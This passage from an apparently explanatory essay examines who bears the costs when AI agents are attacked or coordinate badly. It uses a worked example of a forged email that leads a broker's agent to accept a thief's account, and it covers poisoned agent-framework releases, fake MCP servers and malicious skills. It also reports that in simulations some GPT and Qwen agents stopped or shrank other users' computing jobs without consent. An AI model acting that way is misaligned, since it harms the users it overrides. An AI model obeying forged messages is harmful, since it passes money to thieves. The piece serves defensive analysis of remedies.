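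The customers could pay the broker to switch. If all 500 paid $4.40, they would cover its $2,200 cost, and each would avoid an expected loss of about $68 a year. But someone would have to organise them and make sure that the broker had switched. A2A makes the switch hard to check, because agents can work together without showing each other their memory or tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls such agents "opaque". This protects trade secrets, but it also prevents the workshop from seeing which model reads the broker's email.

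Customers can protect themselves by phoning the sawmill before paying a new account. If half of them do, the stronger model prevents only $19,000 of theft, and the broker would have to bear 32% of the losses before switching saved it money. In Heal and Kunreuther's airline model, each airline that adopted protection made it more attractive to the others. Here, customers' phone calls make the stronger model less attractive to the broker, because both prevent the same kind of theft.

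### One agent each, or one for everybody

Agents can also harm other people's interests when nobody is careless or stealing. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which users had to share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, or a group booking or food order.

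| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. It covers cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When they arrived in one call, the gap was much smaller for three of the five models tested. In the group bookings and orders, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team. The team also did worse when the request concerned safety, such as eating early because of medication.

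A single agent can weigh everyone's needs together, as the two people in Varian's model would if they decided jointly. Separate agents could do nearly as well by bargaining, but in the transcripts they often failed to coordinate. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order received the special request at least 94% of the time, but it often ordered before reading its messages, so it had the request in view when ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

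In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good result for the group could still be bad for a user whose job another agent had stopped.

Different settings needed different remedies. In the clinic, giving every agent a few standing instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent. In the group orders, letting only one lead agent check out hardly helped. A rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases, the agents honoured the request in 73% of them with this rule, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Because the platform enforces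 the rule, owners do not have to trust each other's agents to follow it.

These were simulations with users whose wishes allowed reasonable compromises, and nobody tried to cheat. The results therefore measure the harm from poor coordination between owners, and give little evidence of what a careless or hostile owner would add. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of failures. It distinguishes failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion, and lists factors that make failures more likely, including unequal information and network effects. Both factors are present in the timber order, since the workshop can't see how the broker reads its email, and one forged message can reach every customer who orders from that sawmill.

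### Attacks through the registries

The best-documented attacks so far have targeted the tools that agents' owners install. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's software for building agents, versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 on PyPI, stole login details for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service. The theft happened whenever Python started, even if the developer didn't run an agent. PyPI no longer offers either release, according to *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (The Hacker News, 2026). If a stolen login opens systems that hold customers' data, the harm can reach people who never installed the software.

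Other attackers publish tools of their own. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. The servers launched malware on Windows computers before the agent had used any tool, so a more careful agent would not have prevented the attack.

Skills have the same problem on a larger scale. The security firm Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw that delivered malware to Windows and Mac computers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*). Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied skills and later added code to steal login details, and one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*). Acronis and Zenity sell protection against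 such attacks, and a download does not always lead to a theft, but the numbers are large even if they greatly overstate the harm.

### Remedies and who could enforce them

| Remedy | Who could enforce it | Main cost to a small participant |
|---|---|---|
| Verified agent identity | Partners and platforms, by refusing unsigned agents | A web domain and some technical skill |
| Attested controls | Large customers, platforms and insurers | An assessment with a largely fixed price |
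| Registry screening | Registry operators | Delays and false alarms for developers |
| Isolation between agents | Each owner, for their own agents | Set-up work and more requests for approval |
| Liability for owners | Courts and lawmakers | Insurance, record-keeping and legal risk |
| Rejection of unverified agents | Large platforms | Loss of access until the owner complies |

Much of the current standards work concerns identity. AGNTCY explains that a company normally has to register each of its agents with each partner. A broker with three agents that deal with 40 sawmills would need 120 registrations, each with a secret to protect. A newer method identifies an agent by a web address that its owner controls and a key published there. MCP's current rules recommend this method for parties with no earlier registration, although it is still a draft at the IETF, which sets internet standards.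 NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 and sought comments on how to identify agents and limit what they may do. Its guidance is generally voluntary, so companies, regulators or courts would have to make it binding.

Verifying identity would not have protected the workshop, because the broker's agent did belong to the broker. AGNTCY separates verifying who published an agent from deciding whether to trust them. But the other remedies depend on identity, since a victim can't sue or exclude an owner they can't identify.

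Attested controls would address the broker's carelessness. An assessor could confirm that the broker uses a capable model or makes a phone call before accepting a new account, much as SWIFT's members attest to their security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has offered audits and insurance for agents since 2025, based on its own standard. But a fixed price makes assessment hard to justify for small brokers. If an assessment costs $10,000 a year, the example broker's switch to the stronger model still saves everyone a combined $22,000. For a broker a tenth the size, the switch saves only $3,200 before the assessment, which costs about three times that.

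Registries can screen tools for everyone with little effort, but scanners miss some threats. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR built a harmless fake skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's account, reached 26,000 agents. A scan at publication also can't catch code that an attacker adds later, as in the cases Zenity found. Registries could scan every new version and hold it for a few days, but this would also delay urgent security fixes.

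Isolation is the one remedy that a potential victim can adopt alone. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that software, not written instructions, should enforce the boundaries between an agent and its users, its tools and other agents. An agent should treat another agent's message as a limited contribution, not a command. This stops another agent from taking control of the workshop's agent, but the thief's account number would still get through, because it looked like ordinary information. The workshop would also need a list of approved accounts that no agent can change. A phone call for each new supplier takes a small workshop little effort, though it removes some of the convenience of having an agent.

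Liability would make the broker bear more of the loss. Courts already apply ordinary law to automated systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm on its own. In the example, making the broker pay for a fifth of the losses would be enough to make it switch. If it had to pay for all of them, customers would have no reason to phone the sawmill. Varian found this weakness in strict liability. A negligence rule avoids the problem but needs a standard of care, which NIST's work might eventually supply.

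Liability has two practical limits. A broker with only $5,000 to lose would still not spend $6,000 on the stronger model unless the law required it to carry insurance. The workshop would also have to prove what went wrong inside the broker's system, which could be hard because the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep few or no records.

Large platforms could act faster than courts. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began in 2025 to recognise agents that sign their requests, so that website owners can admit them and block others. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so it has a partly commercial interest in blocking other companies' agents. A small developer can't easily tell whether a platform has refused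 its agent for being unsafe or for being a competitor.

The broker would switch models if losing access to a platform cost it more than $2,200 a year. But a platform, like a large internet carrier, can reject only what has to pass through it, and two agents can contact each other directly over A2A. Payments are easier to control because most go through a bank or a card company. Visa introduced a protocol in October 2025 that helps shops recognise approved agents, but it covers only card purchases, and the workshop paid by bank transfer.
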